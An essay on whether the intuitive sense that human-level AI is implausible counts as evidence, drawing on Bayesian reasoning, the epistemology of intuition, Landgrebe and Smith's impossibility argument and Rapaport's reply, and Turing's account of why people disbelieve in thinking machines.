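# Intuitive implausibility as evidence against human-level AI

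## What the feeling is and what it is said to show

Human-level AI is a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do, at least as well as they do it. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have argued over whether anyone could build one since before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, and many people have met the idea with plain disbelief. They hear that a computer might one day reason, write or do science as a person does, and it strikes them as something that can't be right. This reaction is an *intuition of implausibility*: the immediate impression that a claim cannot be right, which a person has before any argument against it, or without one. Some people leave it there. Others treat the impression as a reason to doubt that human-level AI is possible or near, and their reasoning runs roughly like this:

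1. It seems implausible that a machine could do what human minds do.
2. Such impressions are a fair guide in this matter.
3. So human-level AI is probably impossible, or far off.

The dispute is about premise 2, though people rarely state it. Premise 1 only reports how the idea strikes someone, so there is little point in disputing it. Anyone who grants both premises has little reason to resist the conclusion, which claims only a probability. The remaining question is whether impressions are a fair guide on this particular subject. Someone can be very good at judging a neighbour's excuses and still have no sense of what a very large computation might do.

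One short example is Complexity Digest's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible* (2017), a notice that points readers to an essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Anyone who accepts the title concedes that true AI involves no contradiction and bases the case against it entirely on implausibility. The title alone provides only premise 1, but the notice also raises the question of why, which implies that reasons will follow.

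### Three questions inside one feeling

The phrase "do what human minds do" is slippery. It could mean turning out the same work, or it could mean having thoughts. The conclusion also runs together "never" and "not for a long time", which are very different things to believe. So the feeling may bear on any of three questions:

- The *capability question*: can machines perform as well as humans across intellectual tasks?
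- The *timing question*: will they do so by a given date?
- The *understanding question*: does a machine that performs that well really think, understand or have conscious experience?

A translator who has watched software take over most of her routine work may be sure that machines will eventually match people at every intellectual task, expect this to take another eighty years, and believe that even then the machines will not be conscious. These three views do not contradict each other.

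An impression about one question is therefore not automatically evidence about another. The feeling that "there would be nobody at home" in an AI is evidence against its capability only if we also assume that the work requires a mind with real understanding. Some people believe this, but they need an argument for it beyond the feeling itself.

Researchers who forecast AI usually settle what counts as human-level by definition. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a catalogue of published doubts, defines human-level AI by performance. It deliberately leaves out arguments that a machine might lack some "internal" feature while performing just as well. In this it follows the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that systems with human-level output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The catalogue also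 uses a more precise test from a 2016 survey of AI experts, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than matching people at intellectual work, because it includes cost and manual jobs. Two people who both find human-level AI implausible may therefore have different standards in mind.

### An argued impossibility

Many doubts about human-level AI do not rest on a feeling that it is implausible. AI Impacts listed several, including that the methods of 2019 would need more training data than anyone could gather, that systems would make mistakes in the vast number of improbable situations missing from their training, and that earlier researchers had wrongly expected the methods of their own time to succeed. Some of these worries now look less convincing, but each gave grounds that evidence could strengthen or weaken.

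A bare assertion gives no such grounds, even when it looks like an argument. "Machines can't be creative", stated without support, only repeats premise 1 more confidently. The forum post *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* singles out the move from free will or creativity straight to "no AI". According to the post, a writer whose case depends on only humans being able to do something has to show that only humans can do it. The post is equally harsh about inferring human-level AI from faster chips.

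The most ambitious recent argument is of the other sort. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2023, maintain that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they spell out that they mean "not ever". They extend the claim downwards as well: no engineer will build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher whose work on classifying data became an international standard, so neither is a stranger to computing. Simplified a little, their argument goes:

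1. Human-level AI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
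5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it in software, and human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. The usual simplifications fail for a complex system, because averaging over space and time loses information about it and its next state depends on much more than the last step or two. Turbulence in a moving fluid is one of their simplest examples. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is complicated but not complex in this sense, since it follows strict rules and engineers can predict it almost exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but they claim that the laws are no help because brains are too complex for the mathematics needed to apply them.

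Landgrebe and Smith liken their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. They answer the objection that someone may invent better mathematics by arguing that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance will come. Their expanded second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) appeared after chatbots had spread around the world, and their publisher describes the core argument as unchanged.

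### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, concludes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith establish at most a practical limit of present mathematics. He separates two senses of "cannot". The Epistemic Cannot means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the Logical Cannot means that no such method could exist. The conclusion "not ever" requires the Logical Cannot, but Rapaport thinks the book supports only the Epistemic Cannot.

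His standard for proving impossibility is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof of this result, known as the Halting Problem, derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith cite it to explain what they mean by mathematical impossibility, but they give no comparable proof about brains, and the testimony of Feynman and Heisenberg is no substitute for one. Rapaport had made the general point in an earlier draft, *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). He argued that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's proof has. On this view, human-level AI is unproven, but no one has ruled it out.

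His other objection goes to steps 2 and 3, and it seems to me the more damaging one.

Rapaport uses *simulate* to mean producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and *emulate* to mean following the same procedure, perhaps down to the same data structures. He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that the simulation need not be perfect, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it. People themselves get by with partial and partly wrong pictures of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport asks whether it wouldn't be enough for them to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He compares their argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which may be true but doesn't rule out getting there by rocket.

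Landgrebe and Smith's answer to "good enough", in a passage that Rapaport quotes, is that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results drift exponentially away from reality. This kind of drift is why nobody can forecast the weather on a particular afternoon months ahead. But it is a problem for a model that has to track one particular system from moment to moment, and a machine that does a lawyer's work does not have to track any lawyer's brain. The answer therefore supports step 4 but not step 2, where the argument most needs support. Language models make step 2 even harder to defend, since their builders trained them on text and never modelled a brain.

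The practical limit could still matter. If copying the brain were the only route to human-level AI, and mathematicians had no idea how to begin, it would be sensible to think human-level AI is far off, even without proof that it will never arrive.

A reader who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument is not relying on the feeling. That reader would have to reconsider if someone refuted step 2, but a person who simply finds thinking machines absurd could ignore the refutation, because the feeling never rested on the argument. The two can still mix, since confidence that no future mathematics could be adequate is close to an impression about what is conceivable. Rapaport observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

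### Where AI stands in late 2026

Public AI models are improving rapidly at the work involved in AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In 2026 AI systems also settled several famous open problems in mathematics. They can operate ordinary computer programs too, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The models are weaker at judgement. Newsroom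 America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The writer Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a phrase quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the definition at the head of this section, human-level AI has not arrived, but machines already cover much of the range.

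In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They rely on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as the evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecast also concerns only one occupation, not the full range of intellectual work. Even so, it is supported by arguments and numbers, and someone who rejects it only because it sounds absurd has not addressed them.

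People still draw this inference despite all this, because they can apply it to whatever machines have not yet done. In *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a recorded conversation, the other speaker remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has tried to get a computer to read its opponent in poker. Smith replies that this is just the sort of thing "a brave person might say is impossible", and predicts that no machine will beat people at poker where the players can see each other. Smith has a book-length argument for his view, but a listener who agrees without relying on that argument is concluding that no one could do this because no one has, based only on a sense that it is implausible.

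People also apply the inference to understanding, where machines' past performance is less help in judging it. Rapaport, for example, sees no barrier in principle to human-level AI, yet he wrote in 2023 that language models only look as if they reason, plan and revise their beliefs. John Searle and other philosophers have built thought experiments around a similar impression. If a machine read faces and won at poker, that would refute Smith's prediction but would not settle whether the machine understood the game. Someone who felt sure beforehand that it could not understand the game might feel just as sure afterwards.

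## When a feeling counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A wet street at breakfast is usually good evidence of rain overnight, but it is hardly evidence at all in a town where the council hoses down the streets every morning, because the street would be wet anyway. The same test applies to the feeling that human-level AI is impossible. Many people have this feeling, but how strongly it counts as evidence depends on how likely they would be to have it even if engineers could build such a machine.

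Bayes' rule turns this test into arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains it with a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sick to healthy are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients, but also for 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is therefore three times as likely from a sick patient as from a healthy one, and this number, 3, is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of three in seven, or 43%. The general rule is:

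posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Only the ratio of the two percentages affects how much the odds change. A test that catches 60% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones also has a ratio of 3, so a positive result from it is equally strong evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is possible. Suppose also that people would find it implausible 90% of the time if it were impossible, and 80% of the time if it were possible. If people do find it implausible, the likelihood ratio in favour of "impossible" is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. The odds that it is impossible rise from even to 1.125 to 1, so the 50% chance that it is possible falls to about 47%. If the 80% were 30% instead, the ratio would be 3 and the chance would fall to 25%.

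| Chance of the feeling if human-level AI is impossible | Chance of the feeling if it is possible | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is possible, for someone who has the feeling | The same, for someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 47% | 67% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 88% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | 67% |

The feeling that human-level AI is implausible is evidence against it only to the extent that people would be more likely to have that feeling if human-level AI were impossible than if it were possible. The strength of the feeling doesn't matter, and neither does the number of people who have it, unless fewer would have it if human-level AI were possible. If nearly everyone would have the feeling either way, having it is weak evidence against human-level AI, but lacking it is somewhat stronger evidence in favor, because so few people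 lack it.

The capability, timing and understanding questions each need their own pair of percentages. If someone felt in 1990 that human-level AI could not be near, and would feel the same two years before it arrived, their feeling has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the timing question, so it is almost no evidence about timing. It might still be some evidence about whether such machines are possible at all.

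A likelihood ratio of 3 is stronger evidence than it sounds. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applies likelihood ratios to the understanding question by pooling many possible indicators of consciousness. The pooled ratio for consciousness is about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models of 2024. A ratio below 1 is evidence against consciousness, and 0.43 is as strong as a ratio of 2.3 would be in favour. Anyone who chooses the 30% figure is therefore treating one gut reaction as stronger evidence about what machines can do than all these indicators together provide about whether those models were conscious. That could be right, but it needs some defence.

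### A million people and one cause

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* takes logarithms of the odds, so the pieces add, and forty equal pieces weigh forty times as much as one. If ten people independently found human-level AI implausible, and each person's feeling had a ratio of 1.125, the combined ratio would be about 3.2. Forty people would give a ratio of about 111, enough to lower the probability from 50% to below 1%, and a million would leave no reasonable doubt.

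This can't be right for a feeling that is barely more common if human-level AI is impossible than if it is possible. The mistake is to assume that the reports are independent. Suppose everyone gets the feeling from one source, such as a lifetime spent around simple machines. Say there is a 90% chance that people grow up around such machines if human-level AI is impossible and an 80% chance if it is possible, and that everyone who does so ends up with the feeling. The first report is then enough to establish that people grew up around such machines. The other 999,999 reports were bound to follow, so they add no evidence, and the probability that human-level AI is possible stays at 47%.

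Juries have the same problem. In Condorcet's classical model, jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, so a large enough jury is almost certain to reach a correct majority. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all watch the same trial. They prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one trial out of ten, the limit is 90%.

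If ten people independently came to feel that human-level AI is implausible, their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of a million people who picked up the feeling from one another. Shared enthusiasm for AI is likewise weaker evidence when it comes from everyone watching the same impressive demonstration.

### Counting one opinion twice

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that our intuitions "are simply opinions", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* cites as the simplest account of what intuitions are. This may be true of many people's reaction to human-level AI. They already think it unlikely, and the sense of implausibility is how that opinion feels. If so, the feeling is their prior, and they can't also use it as evidence.

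Suppose a woman has thought about human-level AI for some time and gives it a 25% chance, or odds of 3 to 1 against. She then notices that it strikes her as implausible. If she treats this feeling as new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 against, the odds become 9 to 1 against and her estimate falls to 10%. If she still has the feeling and updates on it again, the odds become 27 to 1 against and her estimate falls below 4%, even though she has learned nothing since her first estimate.

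Michael Huemer's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a thought experiment by Richard Foley that illustrates the same mistake. A man has almost enough evidence to justify a belief, and he adopts it anyway. If merely holding a belief were a reason in its favour, his belief would now have enough support, because he could add the fact that he holds it to his earlier evidence.

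Double counting is harder to spot when someone is reading an argument. A reader might start at 10%, or 9 to 1 against, because human-level AI sounds absurd to him. He then reads an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 3, which should bring the odds to 3 to 1 against and his belief to 25%. Instead, he discounts the argument by the same factor because its conclusion seems absurd, and he stays at 10%. But his starting odds already accounted for the absurdity. If he does this every time, no number of arguments of that strength will change his mind. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* recommends asking instead whether the case is stronger or weaker than one expected. A reader who thinks a claim is absurd will expect very bad arguments for it, so he should raise his probability if they turn out to be only somewhat bad.

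One person's prior can still be evidence for somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the *intuiting*, the psychological fact that someone has an intuition, from the *intuited*, what the intuition is about. Someone who hears that a friend finds human-level AI implausible learns a psychological fact and can weigh it by its likelihood ratio.

### When the reasons are already known

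A feeling can be evidence that the person who has it has reasons, even unspoken ones. Once those reasons are stated, the feeling adds much less evidence. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night. While it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because the time matters only as evidence about whether the sprinkler is on. In probability terms, knowing that the sprinkler is on *screens off* knowing that it is night.

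Yudkowsky applied this to experts and their arguments, but it also applies to feelings. A doubter's sense of implausibility might come entirely from years of watching programs fail at anything outside a narrow task. A listener considers those failures himself and lowers his estimate of the chance of human-level AI from 50% to 40%. If he then hears that the doubter finds it implausible, he should stay at 40%, because he has already taken account of what produced the feeling. If newer programs stop failing in that way, the doubter's reason no longer holds and the feeling is no longer evidence, even if it is as strong as ever.

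This works completely only when the stated reasons are complete. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky had already granted part of this in the post. It is hard to judge a step in an argument without the right experience, and thirty years of it may give someone a sense of the matter that they can't pass on to a listener. An engineer's unease about a design might still be evidence after she has given every reason she can. It is unclear whether anyone has had comparable practice in judging future AI.

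### Trusting what seems true

Philosophers disagree about what a person may believe before anyone has worked out the percentages that Bayes' rule needs, and Huemer (2007) gives the most generous answer. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* defends the principle that if something seems true to you, you thereby have at least some justification for believing it, in the absence of *defeaters*, or grounds for doubt. Something can seem true to you even if you don't believe it. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion knows that they are equal, but one still looks longer. A seeming is also different from a wish, so a person who rejects the idea of human-level AI because she can't bear it gets no support from Huemer's principle unless the idea also seems false to her.

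The principle does entitle an ordinary doubter to lean against human-level AI if it seems impossible to him and he has no grounds for distrusting that impression. He doesn't first have to prove that his impressions are reliable. Huemer argues that critics of the principle undermine their own objection, since they reject it because it seems wrong to them, and so rely on an appearance themselves. Laurence BonJour, one of those critics, replies that this shows at most that *some* appearances justify belief. That seems to me a good reply here, because a person can trust her sense that two and two make four without trusting her sense of what computers will be doing in 2050.

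Huemer's concession is also limited. The justification may be slight, and people to whom human-level AI seems plausible get the same kind of justification for their view. This justification lasts only until a defeater turns up. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the appearance is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, whether or not it is true, as when someone learns that a red-looking object is under a red lamp. A machine that does what seemed impossible is a rebutting defeater. A debunking argument, which traces the feeling to causes that would have produced it whether or not it was correct, would be an undercutting one.

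Critics have challenged Huemer with stranger appearances. Suppose someone looks at a walnut tree and it simply seems to him that it was planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that this person would have some justification if he knew nothing to the contrary, but adds that any normal adult knows people can't tell a planting date by looking. He treats careless impressions similarly. Even a cursory glance at a claim gives some justification, he says, but we generally know that careless judgements go wrong, and this knowledge defeats that justification. On his account, then, someone who finds human-level AI implausible after ten seconds' thought is not in a strong position.

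A harder case for Huemer involves Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and to whom his face looks angry as a result. Huemer accepts that, on his principle, the look of Jack's face gives her some justification for the belief that caused it. Someone convinced that computers are stupid may likewise find that a computer's answer sounds stupid. Treating that impression as support for the conviction would count the same opinion twice, so the arithmetic is a better guide here than Huemer's principle.

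### Rational intuition and hunches

George Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998) makes a much stronger claim for a much smaller class of impressions, rational intuitions, which present their content as necessary. For example, when a person sees that if P then not not P, it seems to her that this could not be otherwise. Bealer holds that such intuitions are evidence because they have a real, though fallible, tie to the truth. The tie is strong only in very good conditions for thinking, which humans perhaps approach by working together over generations.

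We also expect a house to fall when someone digs away its foundations, but Bealer calls this a physical intuition and excludes it because it does not seem that the house *must* fall. He excludes guesses, hunches and common sense too.

Bealer's defense of intuition does not cover most doubts about human-level AI, because what engineers can build, and by when, are questions about the physical world, like the question about the house. The title of the 2017 notice called true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. Anyone who agrees with it cannot use Bealer's defense, since what is logically possible does not seem necessarily false. But Bealer lists the nature of mind, intelligence and consciousness among the central questions of philosophy, and someone to whom it seems that mere computation *could not* amount to understanding may be having the kind of intuition he defends.

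He also offers a way to tell an intuition from a hunch. You may have a hunch that a coin is in my left hand, but the hunch vanishes when I show you the coin in my right. A true intuition persists even when you know it is wrong, as the optical illusion does. If a man was sure that no program could write a decent letter of condolence, and simply stopped thinking so when he read one written by a program, he probably had a hunch.

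Bealer is impressed by how widely people agree in their elementary intuitions about particular cases. This agreement is good evidence only to the extent that people formed their intuitions independently, as with jurors who agree on a verdict. His broader defence of intuition is also disputed. *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, argues that even if he is right about what it takes to grasp a concept, it does not follow that people can answer philosophy's central questions by reflecting on their intuitions.

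### Testing the instrument

Robert Cummins asks for a check before any trust. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) he compares the use of intuitions in philosophy to the use of observations in science, where a theory is only as convincing as the observations behind it. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The right response, as Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, recounts Cummins's argument, was to point the telescope at something of known size and shape and see what distortions it introduced. This is *calibration* in the instrument-maker's sense. (Forecasters use the word for the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen.)

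Cummins thinks philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". Calibrating it would require a check that doesn't depend on intuition. Experts' intuitions can't provide one because they need checking too. A complete theory of the subject could, but anyone who had one could get the answers from it and wouldn't need intuitions.

The usual objection is that this standard would also rule out trusting eyesight. Irikefe points out that an optician tests a patient's eyes with a chart but relies on her own eyes to do so, and if someone has tested hers, that person relied on his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the point as a regress, since if every source needs a separate check before anyone may trust it, so does every check, and nobody can begin. It treats a weaker rule as more plausible, namely that good reason to think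 a source unreliable defeats whatever justification the source would otherwise give, and Huemer could accept this rule.

Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, also soften the demand. They think Cummins overlooked the option of checking intuitions where a check is available and extrapolating to cases where none is, although at the time they found no good way to do this for philosophical intuitions. Irikefe argues that philosophers can already do it.

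Cummins's dilemma largely disappears for the capability question. People have been declaring things beyond machines for decades, and engineers have since built machines that do many of them, so we can check the feeling of implausibility against cases whose answers we know without relying on intuition. The feeling may still be useful for judging abilities that no machine yet has, just as one can test a telescope on towers before turning it to the sky. The same history could also provide rough values for the two percentages in Bayes' rule, by showing how often people had the feeling about things that machines later did and how often they had it about things machines still can't do.

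The towers were not a perfect test, however. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, notes that Galileo's critics exploited the gap between objects on earth and the landscape of the moon, where the telescope might have behaved differently. A defender of the feeling can similarly say that people may have misjudged chess and translation and still be right about the tasks machines have not yet managed. This is a fair point, but it leaves the feeling untested on those tasks, where its defender wants to use it.

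Some people feel that a chatbot can't understand, and others feel that it obviously does. Neither group can check whether it is right, because nobody has an independent way of finding out which machines understand. The feeling that a chatbot understands has a poor reputation because people had it about ELIZA, a very simple early program that imitated a therapist.

Some researchers have responded with the rule that a machine's behaviour is no evidence of cognitive abilities unless there is a theoretical reason to expect them, such as some feature of its design. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, puts the rule in terms of probabilities and finds that it has an absurd consequence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a machine has the crucial feature. With the feature, it has a 40% chance of real understanding, which success on a test would raise to 80%. Without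 the feature it has no chance, so its overall chance of understanding is 20%. The rule requires success to leave that 20% unchanged, so the chance that the machine has the feature has to drop from 50% to 25%. Passing the test would then be evidence that the machine lacks the feature it needs to understand, and failing would be evidence that it has it. Rushing recommends dropping the rule and letting behaviour count according to the best available account of what causes it.

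### What ease of imagining is evidence of

People often express the feeling by saying "I just can't imagine a machine doing that." Hanson raised the general issue in *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, a short post about an exchange between two political writers. Ross Douthat had written that it was easy to imagine a certain kind of middle-class anxiety dominating American politics for twenty years. Will Wilkinson replied that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War, and that the phrase lets a writer avoid showing that something is likely. Hanson asked whether we over- or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine, but did not answer the question.

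Whether a feeling counts as evidence depends on a likelihood ratio. Ease of imagining is evidence only if easily imagined things happen more often than things that are hard to imagine, and that depends on where the images come from. A reader of Hanson's post commented that a scenario may come to mind easily because we saw something like it on television, in which case we should trust it no more than we trust television. For example, films have made talking robots easy to picture, but that is no reason to expect them.

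The same reader described being unable to imagine something as an argument from a failed search, whose strength depends on how good the search was. For example, if human-level AI is possible, a casual thinker might have a 10% chance of thinking of a way it could work. He would fail 90% of the time if it is possible and every time if it is not. His failure is therefore evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of only 1.11, which lowers his probability that it is possible from 50% to 47%. An expert with a 70% chance of finding a way would go from 50% to 23% after the same failure.

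Bealer sharply distinguishes intuition from imagination, since a person can see that a law of logic must hold without picturing anything. Being unable to picture how a machine would write a proof is therefore not an intuition, in Bealer's sense, that it couldn't. Most people who can't picture this have also never tried to design such a machine.

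## Where the feeling comes from

How much the feeling counts as evidence depends on whether people would have it whether or not human-level AI is possible, so its cause matters. Alan Turing gave one of the earliest answers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation, then went through the objections he expected. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he knew he was contradicting a common belief that human abilities are unique, and he happily called himself a heretic. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing, said that Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as a penetrating piece of philosophy. Turing's answer is therefore one side's account of why the other side disagrees, and it needs checking.

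### Thousands of small machines

Many of the objections took the form "machines may do everything you have mentioned, but you will never make one do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new. People usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing thought they came from experience with existing machines. People see thousands of machines in their lifetimes. These machines are ugly, each does one narrow job and is useless for even a slightly different one, and none varies its behaviour much. People naturally conclude that machines have to be like that.

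Turing called this scientific induction, meaning generalising from the cases one has seen to all cases, and thought people mostly do it unconsciously. A burnt child who avoids fire, for example, generalises without putting a rule into words. This would explain why the conclusion feels like an immediate impression to the man, who doesn't remember the thousands of machines he drew it from.

Turing compared people who judge what machines can do by the machines they have seen to English children, most of whom decide that "everybody speaks English, and that it is silly to learn French". Such a child has plenty of evidence, but all of it comes from England, so meeting another thousand neighbours would not help. Turing said that reliable generalisations about the works and customs of mankind require investigating a very large part of space and time. Someone who had seen only looms, typewriters and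 cars had seen a very small part of the range of possible machines.

Turing also thought those machines could all store very little. He wrote that complaining that a machine can't behave in many different ways is just saying that it can't have much storage capacity. Until shortly before 1950, storage for even a thousand digits was very rare. The computer at Manchester could hold about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing was thinking of machines with a billion by the end of the century. An ordinary phone now holds about a trillion.

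The observation that each machine has one purpose doesn't hold for digital computers. With enough storage and speed, and the right instructions, one computer can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which René Descartes relied on that observation, three centuries before digital computers. He argued that reason works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a particular organ for each action, and that no machine could in practice have enough organs for all the contingencies of life. He also found it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. His was a fair generalisation from clockwork, but a computer can take on a new task with new instructions and no new organs.

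Turing had one piece of evidence that the feeling can be wrong. A few years before he wrote, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people disbelieved accurate accounts of what the machines could do if they weren't also told how the machines worked.

Turing noticed that explaining how a machine could do something does little to impress listeners, because they think any mechanical method must be "rather base". A claim that sounds incredible at first can therefore seem trivial once the method is explained.

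### Superiority and surprise

Turing called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection when people argue that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most people who think about the subject. He thought we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, because then we cannot lose our position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. If he was right, the disbelief of highly educated people is weaker evidence against human-level AI than it seems.

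Turing thought that consolation would be more appropriate than refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds no argument here, only the fears that we would lose our best reason for thinking ourselves superior and that machines might supplant or dominate us. These fears give someone who has them a reason not to build thinking machines, but no reason to think that nobody can build them.

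The fear is common today. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US adults in which 64% agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% preferred the statement that AI will free people from routine tasks and let them find greater meaning. Turing was describing people whose fear makes them deny that machines could do such things, but most of these respondents chose a statement that presupposes machines will do them. Many people apparently dread the prospect without disbelieving it. The poll is only a rough guide to what they expect, though, because it seems to have given no option to people who thought both statements were wrong.

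Turing's last explanation concerns surprise. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. In one version of her objection, a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He predicted that his critic would attribute these surprises to a creative act by Turing and give the machine no credit.

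He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. If this were true, a programmer who knew a machine's instructions would already know everything it could do. Chess shows that it is false, because the rules fit on a page and people who have learned them still don't know the best move. Rushing recounts that in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that led commentators to credit it with genius. Its designers knew the rules of Go and had written the program, but they couldn't tell from this what it would play. Someone who tries to imagine a thinking machine has the same difficulty, because they can easily picture a list of dull instructions but will find it very hard to picture what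 follows from carrying out trillions of them.

### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have since run experiments on related questions, mostly on how much of a mind people think machines have. They have done much less work on what people think machines could do.

Paul Bloom argues that people are intuitive dualists, who from early childhood think of minds and bodies as different kinds of thing. If he is right, a machine may strike people as the wrong kind of thing to have a mind, however well it performs. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. The judgements varied along two main dimensions, *agency* (capacities such as planning, memory and self-control) and *experience* (capacities such as pain, hunger and joy). People gave the robot moderate agency and hardly any experience. Agency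 is closer to the capability question and experience to the understanding question.

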